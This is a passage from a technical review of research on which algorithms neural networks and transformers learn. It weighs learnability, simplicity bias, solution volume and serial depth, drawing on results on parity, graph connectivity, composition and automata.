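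*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proves that a two-layer network can learn this staircase from a number of examples proportional to the number of input bits, *d*, and that the product alone needs more. In the paper's setting, a function can be learned from that many examples only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. This condition is also almost sufficient, with exceptions among some very symmetric functions.

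In *The staircase property* (2021), Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on 30-bit inputs with two separate targets, the product of ten bits and the ten-step staircase that ends in that product. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms from shortest to longest, but made no progress on the product alone. So the network can compute the ten-bit product, but gradient descent found weights that do so only when the target included the shorter terms. The time it takes to compute the product can't explain this difference.

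Learning takes longer when a function's terms introduce many new input bits at once. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) defines a function's leap as, roughly, the largest number of new bits that any term introduces when the terms come in the best order. It conjectures that the number of training steps grows as *d* to the power of the leap, where *d* is the number of input bits. In two examples from *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022), *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ has a leap of 2, because no term introduces *x*₁ or *x*₂ separately, and *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₄ has a leap of 3. With 100 input bits, the conjectured numbers of steps are on the order of 10,000 and a million. The supporting proofs cover learners that use only correlations, and a modified form of gradient descent on particular functions.

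### Tasks with no local clues

Most sequential tasks are not sums of products, so Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a measure called globality that applies to any sequence of tokens. A task's globality is the smallest number of input tokens that together give a learner noticeable information about the answer, if it already knows how often each token occurs. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if globality stays bounded as inputs grow.

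Their main example is a graph that is either one cycle of 2*n* nodes or two separate cycles of *n* nodes. The model sees a shuffled list of edges and has to say whether two marked nodes are connected. Following the edges one by one solves the task easily, but any *n* − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so globality is at least *n*. A GPT-2-style transformer with 10 million parameters failed at *n* = 7, where the graph has only 14 edges, after 100,000 training steps on 512 fresh examples each. For models with 25 and 85 million parameters, the amount of training needed still rose steeply with *n*.

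Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proved the negative half of the conjecture for a variant with three cycles. The positive half is hard to reconcile with full parity, where the number of 1s determines the answer and globality is therefore as low as possible. Yet Hahn and Rofin's theorem and several experiments suggest that transformers have trouble with this task. Low globality may be necessary for learning but not sufficient.

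### Composition and the effect of easier examples

For some tasks, theorists have worked out both how fast a transformer can compute the answer and how hard the fast solution is to find. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies one such task, *k*-fold composition. An item starts in one of *N* positions and goes through *k* rounds of shuffling. Each round applies a hidden shuffle, which is the same in every example, and then a shuffle given in the input. The network must learn the hidden shuffles from examples and report the item's final position.

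The obvious algorithm follows the item through all *k* rounds. A transformer can do this in log₂ *k* + 1 layers when *k* is a power of two, so 16 rounds take 5 layers. The first layer computes where every position goes in each round. The next layer joins neighbouring rounds into pairs, the one after joins pairs into fours, and so on.

Training on 16-round examples alone gives gradient descent little useful signal. A network that follows the item correctly through 15 rounds and then stops is right only one time in *N*, because the last shuffle in the input is random. Wang and colleagues prove that any statistical query learner needs either a number of queries or a level of precision exponential in *k*. In principle, about *kN* log *N* examples contain enough information to identify the hidden shuffles.

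Gradient descent can learn the 16-round task with a number of examples polynomial in *N* and *k* if the training data also contain questions about 1, 2, 4 and 8 rounds. The easier questions can come before the harder ones or be mixed with them. When they are mixed, the layers still learn in order, because a layer gets no useful gradient until the one below it produces something other than a uniform average. In one experiment, a standard transformer learned four-round composition from 100,000 mixed examples of one, two and four rounds, but the same kind of network failed when all the examples had four rounds.

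The fast solution has the same runtime under both kinds of training data, so runtime can't explain why training finds it only with the easier examples. Wang and colleagues fix part of each layer to match the doubling algorithm, and the lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 correspond exactly to the partial results it needs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that gradient descent would find this algorithm without that help.

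### When the algorithm does not fit the data

Training data can also keep a network from learning an algorithm that it could run. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to tell which nodes of a graph are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve this exactly when the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes, is at most 3^*L*. Each layer multiplies three copies of its table of known connections, so the distance it covers triples. If the weights are not negative, the limit is tight, because any such network fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^*L* + 1.

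A two-layer network can therefore handle distances up to 9. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random 20-node graphs, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, where the largest distance is also 9, it almost never got the whole graph right. It had learned to rely on a node's degree (its number of edges), since two nodes with many edges are usually connected in random graphs.

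According to the analysis, this happens because of graphs beyond the limit. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the exact algorithm, only the degree heuristic can label them correctly, so the gradient strengthens it. Disconnected graphs weaken the heuristic, because it predicts connections that don't exist. If nearly all the training graphs are within the limit, the second effect is stronger and the model keeps the exact algorithm. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with a diameter above 9, the standard transformer also succeeded on the chains. A small share of such graphs in the training data did little harm.

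This mostly supports the explanation from limited depth, and it also shows that a few examples too deep for the network can worsen what it learns about the rest. It doesn't test for a speed preference, because the heuristic and the exact algorithm make different errors and the exact algorithm is also parallel.

Depth is only part of the explanation. Adding layers to the original set-up did not help, even though three layers can cover a distance of 27 and no path in a 20-node graph is longer than 19. Training graphs can also be too easy. One-layer networks trained only on graphs with diameters up to 2 failed on distances of 3, even though one layer is enough to handle them.

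### Showing the steps

The most direct way to make a long computation learnable is intermediate supervision, which trains the network on the steps as well as the answer. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that this works for recurrent networks learning the parity of a hidden subset containing half of the input bits. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million possible subsets of 16. The training data break the computation into a tree, giving the parities of 8 pairs of bits, then of 4 groups of four, then of 2 groups of eight, and finally the answer. Each label depends on only two earlier values, so to predict the first label, the network has to find the right pair of bits among 496.

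During training, the network receives the correct earlier steps as input, a method called teacher forcing. In use, it relies on its own earlier steps, which may be wrong, but the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If 15 steps each fail 0.1% of the time, the final error rate is at most 1.5%. Wies and colleagues prove that training this way succeeds in a polynomial number of updates. They extend the result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, including some that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn from answers alone.

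In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended this to a one-layer transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output. With teacher forcing, the transformer can learn any hidden parity in a single gradient update. Without it, training takes a logarithmic number of updates if extra data let the model check its own steps.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a solution's speed doesn't determine whether gradient descent can learn it. The fast solution counts the bits in one layer, but a network trained only on answers doesn't learn it once the parity is long enough. A network trained on the steps learns a slower solution, which builds up parities from pairs over as many as *k* − 1 passes (15 for 16 bits). If low runtime made solutions easier to learn, we would expect the opposite.

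One weakness is that Kim and Suzuki fix the part of the network after attention so that it can only multiply two bits. Their network can't count 16 bits at once, so the slow solution is the only one it can implement. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, which don't have this restriction, to write out a running parity (*x*₁, then *x*₁*x*₂, then *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, and so on). Each entry depends only on the previous one and one new bit, so globality falls from *k* to 2, and the transformers learned the task easily.

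A network can learn the steps without learning a procedure that works at any length. In the cycle task, transformers that wrote out a 6-step search failed when the search needed 12 steps. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues fixed this by limiting the model's input to the question and its latest state, which forces it to learn one reusable update. With this change, transformers trained on parities of up to 30 bits succeeded on parities of 50 to 55 bits.

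Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found a theoretical limit on such generalization. Under an idealized model of learning, a transformer that writes its steps with a fixed set of symbols is guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs only on problems in the class TC⁰. Constant-depth circuits with counting gates can solve these problems, which include parity. So even when a model writes out a long chain, a shallow circuit may also be able to compute the part that generalizes reliably to longer inputs. The limit disappears if the model can use new symbols to mark positions as inputs grow.

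Recurrent networks can learn some multi-step computations from little supervision. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers that read, write and move on a grid, as a person does with pencil and paper. The training data included an expert's actions but not its internal state. From 25 examples of binary addition with at most three digits, the controllers learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Discrete controllers extracted from the trained networks provably carry out the schoolbook algorithm, which is fully sequential.

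### Does supervision change the task?

When the loss covers the intermediate steps, a network that counts the bits and writes only the answer scores badly. Gradient descent is therefore not choosing a slow algorithm over a fast one that would do equally well, which weakens the case against a speed preference.

Counting wouldn't save time here either. A transformer that writes a running parity uses one forward pass per entry, however it computes the entry. Within each pass, combining the previous entry with one new bit takes less work than recounting all the bits. A preference for little computation per pass would therefore favour the running parity too.

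Written steps also give a model more computation, but extra computation isn't always enough without information about the steps. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues prove that a transformer that gets feedback only on its answer can't learn to beat chance on their three-cycle task, even if it can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens.

The objection applies less to the experiment on four-round composition, because the easier examples are separate questions and a four-round question still requires only its final answer. The hard task and the network are the same with or without the easier examples, but the network learns the task only when they are mixed into the training data. This supports the claim that gradient descent can fail to find fast solutions, but it isn't evidence about slow ones, since the network may well have learned the doubling algorithm.

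*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) starts from a one-layer transformer trained on a problem easier than parity. That problem amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match. When the researchers apply the trained network repeatedly to its own output, it computes parity with no further training. Gradient descent had already learned the step that parity requires, but the researchers supplied the instruction to repeat it.

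None of this shows whether a network that had already learned the tally would keep it when trained on answers alone. The theorem about a single gradient update can't settle that, because it covers training only up to the point where the network has learned the steps.

### A long chain that training gets around

Arguments that a computation is too hard to learn can also fail. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used a graph with many arms of equal length that meet at a root. Given the end node of an arm, the model has to write the path to it from the root. The first node after the root is the hardest, because the model has to know which arm leads to the given node. The obvious way to find out is to follow the edges back from that node, one at a time.

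When the graph appears in the prompt, transformers trained to predict the next token fail at this even on small graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead used one fixed graph and trained the model to memorize its edges in both directions, along with the full paths for some of the arms. They then tested it on the remaining arms, whose full paths it had never seen. If the model stored each edge as a separate fact, it would need to chain together one lookup for each edge in the arm, and learning to do that without feedback on the steps should take exponential time. Yet the model succeeded even on very large graphs.

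The model had stored the graph differently, using vectors for nodes that reflected their distances in the graph, even between nodes that never appeared together in training. It can then find the right arm in roughly one step, by comparing positions, instead of through a long chain of lookups. This shows that an informal hardness argument can go wrong by assuming a particular way of storing facts. It does not contradict the theorem on *k*-fold composition, where the input contains new random shuffles each time and the learner sees only final answers.

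A network that replaces a long chain with a single comparison is weaker evidence for a speed preference than it looks, because the geometry also appears when the model trains only on edges, with no paths to find. Speed can't explain the geometry in that case, since recalling an edge takes one step with either the geometry or a lookup table. Ease of discovery doesn't obviously explain it either. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the geometry emerges even where it is much harder to find than the table, and even where it is no more compact. In a simpler two-layer model, they trace it to a bias in training toward the broad structure of the graph, but they leave open why transformers share that bias.

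## Simplicity bias and the order in which features are learned

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers that stored a graph as a map even where neither speed nor ease of discovery seemed to require it, so something else can shape what a network learns. One candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to compute simple functions. If shallow solutions are usually the simple ones, this bias could produce them without any preference for speed. But researchers measure simplicity in several ways, and the measures can give conflicting results.

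### Three meanings of "simple"

A function can be simple because a short program computes it (low Kolmogorov complexity), because its output rarely changes when one input bit changes, or because a network can compute it in few serial steps (low serial depth). Researchers often measure the second kind of simplicity by average sensitivity, as in Hahn and Rofin's theorem on transformers.

By two of these measures, 8-bit parity is simple. A one-line program computes it, and the counter needs only two serial steps. But flipping any bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is 8, the highest value possible. A random function, with the answer for each of the 256 strings set by a coin toss, usually has a shortest program of about 256 bits. Each string has its own toss, so flipping a bit changes the answer about half the time, and the average sensitivity is about 4. A network with one hidden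 unit for each string can look up the answer in two serial steps. Parity is therefore simpler than the random function by program length, more complex by sensitivity, and equal in depth.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists other definitions of simplicity, such as the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, the number of parameters a model needs, and how easily a linear readout finds a feature in an untrained network. Paren expects all of them to agree on most functions outside carefully constructed examples. Parity is one of those examples, so results from the many simplicity bias experiments that use it need careful interpretation.

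A bias toward simple functions can explain why a network uses one feature of the data and not another, but not why it learns one of two algorithms that compute the same function, as with the tally and the counter.

### Predictivity and availability

Two studies from 2020 found that this bias can be strong. Harshay Shah and colleagues reported, in Paren's summary, that networks can rely solely on the simplest feature, and that this can hurt generalization even when the simple feature is less predictive than a complex one. Common remedies such as ensembles helped little. Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen gave networks images with two equally predictive features and found that the networks mostly represented only one, usually the one that was easiest to decode linearly before training. Sometimes the networks preferred a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label over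 a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, then separated two properties that such results mix together. A feature's predictivity is how often it gives the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features, a "core" feature that was right 90% of the time and a "shortcut" that was no more predictive, and embedded both in inputs of 100 numbers. They controlled availability through amplification, which multiplies a feature's contribution to the input, and nesting, which first passes the feature through random nonlinear layers that the trained network has to undo. They trained each network on 3,200 examples and compared its reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

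When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one set of runs where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut than shallow ones.

A preference for fast algorithms can't explain these results, because neither feature was nested. A network can compute either one with a single weighted sum, so both take the same number of serial steps. Amplifying a feature does change how fast gradient descent learns it. In a linear unit, the gradient for a weight and the weight's effect on the output are both proportional to the input. A feature 64 times as strong therefore changes the output 64², or 4,096, times as fast at the same learning rate. But unequal learning speeds don't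 fully explain the results, because linear networks trained on such data ended up with little bias. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

Varying how deeply a feature is nested comes closer to varying serial depth. Networks relied more on the shortcut when the core feature was more deeply nested, as we would expect if they preferred fast algorithms. But undoing several random layers is harder to learn than undoing none, so learnability would also explain this result.

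### How one feature blocks another

As in the discussion of parity, every weight's gradient contains the factor *f*(*x*) − *y*, the network's error. Once one feature predicts every training label, this factor is zero and no other feature receives any gradient, however useful it might be on new data. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the error shrinks without reaching zero. For two classes, the size of the error is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The error falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.01 when *p* reaches 0.99, so a feature the network hasn't learned by then gets a signal 50 times weaker than at the start. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect in 2021 and named it gradient starvation.

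The same mechanism can make a network look as if it preferred fast algorithms. If a shallow and a deep algorithm both fit the training data and the network learns the shallow one faster, the shallow one removes the error before the deep one has developed, regardless of how long either takes to run.

If the early feature is right only 90% of the time, a network can remove the error on the other 10% of examples either by learning something better or by memorizing those examples. Paren tested this with six features, each a parity of bits in its own part of the input. Five weak features involved 2 to 6 bits each and agreed with the label 60% of the time. A strong feature always agreed with the label but involved up to 14 bits. With 8,000 training examples, a transformer and a plain feedforward network both reached about 99.9% training accuracy, but neither learned to use the strong feature well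 when it involved 10 or more bits, unless the weak features involved only 2.

When Paren supplied new examples at every training step, which made memorization impossible, the plain network improved in every case, but the transformer often did worse. Counting takes two computational steps for any number of bits, so the number of steps needed to compute the answer doesn't explain the transformer's difficulty.

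In experiments with a single parity, half the bits in each *d*-bit string determined the label. For *d* = 18, the transformer was still at chance on its training data after 10,000 steps on 80,000 examples. After 100,000 steps, it labeled both training and new strings perfectly. It reliably learned the parity for 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples in 10,000 steps, but failed beyond 10 bits when every example was new. More varied data slowed learning, even though the network could represent the function.

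Paren found that transformers tolerated wrong labels better than plain networks but had more trouble with larger parities. This comparison is loose because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used a different learning rate and regularization.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified attention layer for which the order of learning can be calculated. The layer learns the directions of variation in its input one at a time. Early in training, the weight *v* for a direction with variance λ grows at a rate proportional to λ²*v*². Growing from a tiny initial value *v*₀ takes a time of roughly 1/(λ²*v*₀), so a direction with twice the variance takes a quarter as long. All the directions use the same kind of attention head, so they take the same number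 of steps to compute and differ only in their variance.

The order in which a network learns features also depends on the optimizer. Gangavarapu and colleagues prove that sharpness-aware minimization, a variant of gradient descent that steers away from sharp minima, spreads learning more evenly over the directions. Repeating the examples that a model learns late has a similar effect, and improved the accuracy of several small language models on mathematical problems by up to 18% in relative terms. Neither method changes how long the trained model takes to run.

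### Teaching the hard feature first

If simple features dominate only because networks learn them first, reversing the order should remove their advantage. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with a four-layer feedforward network trained on 32-bit strings. The network had two outputs, one for a single bit and one for the parity of four other bits. It learned both perfectly, but the single bit explained over 50% of the variation between strings in the last hidden layer and the parity only about 5%, according to a later article by the same group, *Representation biases* (2025).

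When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network to master the parity before adding the single bit, the gap narrowed but the easy feature still dominated. Part of the remaining gap came from how they measured it. A network can build a parity from different intermediate patterns, which a measure of the final parity alone misses, so they also counted variation linked to any of the 16 patterns that four bits can form. By this measure, the gap vanished when the network had learned the parity first but stayed large when it had learned both features together.

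Learning order therefore has a lasting effect on a network. Both training schedules produced networks with the same layers and the same perfect answers, so runtime can't explain the difference between them. But minimizing the loss required both features, so the experiment didn't force a choice between them. A feature can also explain little of the variation in a layer and still fully determine one of the outputs. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that the hard feature is hard by several overlapping measures. It needs a deeper or wider network, more training steps and more data, so any advantage that remains when the order changes could come from depth, learnability or simplicity.

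### A trap for transformers

*Trapped by simplicity*, by Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), isolates sensitivity better than most experiments do. They computed labels from the original strings, flipped random bits in the strings, and tested whether networks trained on the altered strings with the original labels would still learn the original function.

With such noise, the best predictor is usually a less sensitive function. Suppose the label is 1 only for the string 111, and each bit has a 30% chance of flipping. If the network receives 111, the probability that the original string was also 111 is 0.7³, or about 34%. The best guess is 0 even for this input, so a network that always answers 0 makes the fewest mistakes. This constant function has an average sensitivity of 0, compared with 0.75 for the original function.

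Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 relevant bits. On noisy strings, the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy, but they recovered the original function only when it was about as sensitive as the best predictor and nearly as accurate. Parity is an exception, because noise doesn't change which function predicts it best. Transformers learned the parity of 4 of 20 bits from noisy strings, and succeeded more often than LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

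In the random functions, lower sensitivity and higher accuracy went together, so either could explain why the transformers moved away from the original function. Peters and colleagues therefore built a case in which a much less sensitive "trap" function predicted the noisy labels almost exactly as well as the original. The transformers moved toward the trap. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity and carefully tuned its strength, the transformers learned the original function instead. LSTMs also failed to learn the original function, but they failed because they memorized the training data.

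This is good evidence for a bias toward low sensitivity, although the trap still had a slight advantage in accuracy by construction. It reveals little about speed, because Peters and colleagues didn't match the two functions for serial depth. The cure worked by changing the reward for sensitivity without changing the network's runtime, which suggests that depth was not the obstacle.

### Why more data can change the choice

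If networks generally prefer short descriptions, they should switch from simple features to complex ones as the amount of data grows. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as a compressor. Each solution's total length is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to correct its predictions on all *N* examples. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut has the smaller total up to *N* = 900/0.4, or 2,250 examples, and the better rule has the smaller total after that.

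Marty and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as small or large. The digit's shape determined the label, apart from some noise. Its colour was an easier but less reliable clue. A watermark in the last column of pixels showed which of several sources the image came from, and this helped a network to interpret the other clues. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. In a second series of experiments, they began with shape and later used the watermark. Increasing the number of watermark patterns delayed that switch. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

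The agreement is impressive, but it doesn't favour simplicity over learnability as an explanation. Marty and colleagues estimate a solution's description length by training a network on more and more data and adding up its excess errors before it converges. A solution therefore counts as "simple" if a network learns it from few examples. The theory uses how quickly networks learn each feature to predict which one a network will use, which is close to the learnability explanation.

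### Guessing weights instead of training them

Gradient descent complicates all these experiments. A network might favour simple functions because training leads to them or because they take up most of the weight space. A procedure called guess-and-check separates these explanations by removing training. The experimenter draws random weights until some setting fits the training data, then tests that network on new examples. This selects each function that fits the data in proportion to the volume of weight space that produces it. Because the procedure doesn't use gradients, there is no training path and no order in which features are learned.

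Volume might favour simple solutions because they constrain fewer weights. Suppose each weight can take one of three values. If a solution needs 20 particular weights to have the right values and works whatever the others are, one random setting in 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) will implement it. If it needs 40 weights to be right, only one in 3⁴⁰ will, so guess-and-check will find it about 3.5 billion times less often.

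Schmidhuber and Hochreiter (1996), in *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms*, applied random guessing to recurrent networks. They repeatedly drew all the weights at random between −100 and 100 until a network correctly classified 100 training sequences, each 500 to 600 symbols long. For parity, a network with one hidden unit took 2,906 guesses on average, and one with ten hidden units but fewer connections took 250. The guessed networks then classified all 100 test sequences correctly.

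Methods designed for such tasks did worse. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi had tested six of them on parity strings of only 25 to 50 symbols. Simulated annealing, which doesn't use gradients, was the only one to reach zero error, and it took about 810,000 trials. A method that passed discrete error signals back through the network took 54,000 trials and still misclassified 5% of strings.

The guessed networks ran the tally. Roughly one random setting in 2,906 did this, whereas a network that answered at random would fit 100 labels with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The tally therefore had a large solution volume in these networks, but gradient methods had great trouble reaching it. The difficulty clearly lay in learning the solution, and neither long runtime nor high sensitivity made it rare.

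Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) report in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* that guessing typically finds flat minima, where small changes in the weights do little harm. By contrast, Hahn and Rofin proved that parity solutions in transformers are sharp and isolated once strings are long enough. The same function can therefore occupy a large volume of weight space in one architecture and a tiny one in another, so calling a function "simple" without naming the architecture predicts little.

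These networks were tiny, however, and guessing doesn't extend far beyond them. Schmidhuber and colleagues report that a little noise in the input raised the number of guesses needed for parity to 41,400. They recommend guessing only as a check on whether a benchmark is too easy. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber later solved a task that guessing could not solve quickly. They used a recurrent network designed to keep gradients from vanishing. Recurrent networks also have to read one symbol at a time, so guessing could not have found a parallel algorithm.

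### Does volume explain generalization in larger networks?

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues revived guess-and-check in 2023 to test whether gradient descent is what makes modern networks generalize. They also tried pattern search, which tests changes to the weights without using gradients. They found that networks from both methods were about as accurate on new data as those trained by stochastic gradient descent. They could make this comparison only with small training sets, because the expected number of guesses is one divided by the share of weight settings that fit the data, and each added example can only reduce that share.

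Researchers dispute whether the result holds for larger networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) examines matrix factorization, a simplified problem in which a product of weight matrices must reproduce partly observed data. It proves that guess-and-check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider, eventually becoming worse than gradient descent, but generalizes better as the number of matrices grows. Volume can therefore explain generalization without gradient descent in some networks but not others.

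*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable result for ordinary ReLU networks. Suppose the network has width *W* and depth *D*, and a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* could produce the labels. Then a random weight setting that fits *n* examples has an error rate of at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms. With *W* = 1,000, *D* = 20, *w* = 10 and *d* = 3, the product *wdWD* is 600,000, while the large network has about 19 million weights. So the number of examples required depends much more on the size of the smallest network that could produce the labels than on the number of weights in the large one. The bound still grows with width, so it doesn't contradict the result on matrix factorization.

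The factor *d* in this bound matters for the debate about speed because volume may favour shallow solutions for reasons of precision alone. For the small network to have any volume, its weights must be able to vary slightly without changing the answers. In a generic deep network, a small change in an early layer can grow at every later layer, so the weights have to be more precise and fewer settings work. But the bound is only an upper limit on the error, and Madhow and Wang describe deep networks that are much more stable than the generic case.

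The number of weights needed may favor either the faster or the slower algorithm. The 8-bit counter uses 64 weights just to add up the bits. A tally needs only a few weights for each flip, but an ordinary network has to store a new copy of them in every layer, while a recurrent or looped network stores them once. We can't tell from runtime alone which algorithm has more volume.

Chris Mingard and colleagues took the comparison between training and volume further in papers from 2021 and 2025. According to Madhow and Wang, these papers treat stochastic gradient descent as if it randomly sampled the settings that fit the data. The 2025 paper concludes that networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor, a strong bias toward functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. If this is right, volume could explain much of what trained networks have in common, but not the effects of learning order that Lampinen and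 colleagues found, because random samples have no order.

### Simplicity before training

Researchers can also study random networks without fitting them to data. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many kinds of network, plotted each network's output over a two-dimensional grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting picture in three ways: the frequencies of the waves that make it up, the order of the polynomials that describe it, and how well a standard compression method shrinks it. The three measures mostly agreed.

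Teney and colleagues found that nearly all random networks with ReLU units computed simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Width made no difference. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals in a layer, kept complexity from growing with the weights. Multiplying signals by one another, as attention does, increased complexity. The bias in random networks carried over to trained ones, and some architectures with a bias toward complexity were better at learning tasks such as modular arithmetic. Simplicity bias therefore depends on design choices and is not a property of all neural networks.

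Transformers, too, seem to have this bias before training. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) found that random transformers are more biased toward low-sensitivity functions than random recurrent networks are. During training, both kinds of network learned low-sensitivity functions first, but the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions.

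Teney and colleagues found that residual connections, which add each layer's result to its input, reduced complexity to among the lowest levels for every type of unit and at every depth. These connections let signals bypass the layers, so the layers' effects don't accumulate. Transformers have residual connections throughout, so a transformer may behave like a much shallower network before training can favour speed. But the three measures describe only the function a network computes, not the algorithm it uses.

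### The experiment that is missing

Researchers can change the order of learning to test whether the path of training matters, and draw weights at random to test whether the volume of weight space a solution occupies matters. Neither method can distinguish a fast solution from an easily learned or high-volume one unless the experimenter also controls how many serial steps each solution needs. In most of the experiments described here, the easy feature needed no more serial steps than the harder one.

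The watermark study comes close to an exception. Looking up a watermark in a list takes few serial steps, since one layer can compare it with every pattern at once, but a network has to memorize the whole list. Networks relied on the digit's shape until they had plenty of data, which suggests that being quick to compute did little to make networks use the watermark. But Marty and colleagues didn't measure how many layers each feature needs, and a shallow network can also recognize digits fairly well.

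A direct test would train a network on data where two features predict the label equally well, then test it on inputs where they disagree. One feature would be fast to compute but slow to learn, such as the parity of 4 hidden bits out of 50, which takes two serial steps. The other would need many layers but be quick to learn, such as a long computation whose partial results also appear in the training signal, as in a staircase function. The network should rely on the parity if it strongly prefers fast algorithms, and on the long computation if ease of learning matters more.

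The two controls that Hermann and colleagues used would allow a finer version of this experiment. Nesting determines how many layers a network needs to recover a feature, and amplification changes how fast it learns the feature. An experimenter could nest one feature deeply, then amplify it in the input until separate networks learned the two features equally fast. If networks trained on both features still preferred the shallow one, learning speed could not be the reason. Solution volume could still explain the preference, so the experimenter would also have to draw random weights for networks small enough for random guessing to find a fit, and check whether the networks that fit the data showed the same preference.

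Even then, whichever feature is learned first in a given run could leave too little gradient for the network to learn the other. The experimenter could avoid this by teaching the network each feature separately before training it on data where either is enough, much as some experiments on looped transformers start from weights that already run an algorithm. If the network then stopped using the deep feature only when a second task left fewer layers available for it, that would be evidence that the amount of computation each feature requires had influenced which one the network used.

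## Which algorithms transformers learn for tracking state

Much of the evidence that transformers learn shallow parallel algorithms comes from state tracking, the task of computing the state reached after a sequence of updates, such as the order of cards after several shuffles. The obvious algorithm applies the updates one at a time. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers with far fewer layers than updates could still learn such tasks.

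### A hundred updates in sixteen layers

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol. Parity is the simplest, with two states. Others added numbers modulo 3 to 8, moved a marker along a short line with a wall at each end, kept track of nested brackets, or shuffled four or five objects. Each input was a random sequence of 100 symbols, and the transformer had to give the state after every symbol. The transformers had between 1 and 16 layers. Every training step used new sequences, so memorization could not help.

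For every automaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth tracked the state with more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. One layer was enough to track a marker on a line of four positions, and two were enough for parity, but tracking the full set of shuffles of five objects took 13. Typical runs did worse. The median two-layer network got only 83% of the parity states right, and accuracy sometimes fell later in training.

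None of these networks could apply one update per layer, because that takes 100 layers and the deepest network had 16. Liu and colleagues point out that a transformer with a layer for every update could run the sequential algorithm, but they did not train one. Any network that succeeded had to use a shortcut, so their results can't show whether training prefers shortcuts to sequential solutions. Limited depth is enough to explain the shortcuts, but the experiment doesn't rule out any of the other explanations.

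Some algorithms fall between the two extremes. A 16-layer network could apply seven updates per layer, covering 105 updates in 15 layers. If each layer looked up the combined effect of its seven updates in a table, the table would need 128 entries for parity and about 2 million for shuffles of five objects, where eight different shuffles could occur at each step. A partly sequential solution was therefore possible for parity, and Liu and colleagues did not work out which algorithm most of their networks used.

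Some networks also did badly for reasons other than limited depth. Two of the tasks involved only even permutations, those that an even number of swaps can produce. The best seven-layer network was almost perfect on even permutations of five objects but reached only 91% on those of four. Yet an exact solution for five objects also works for four, because the fifth object can stay where it is. Liu and colleagues suspect that the five-object task was easier to learn because its labels are more informative, with 60 possible states instead of 12.

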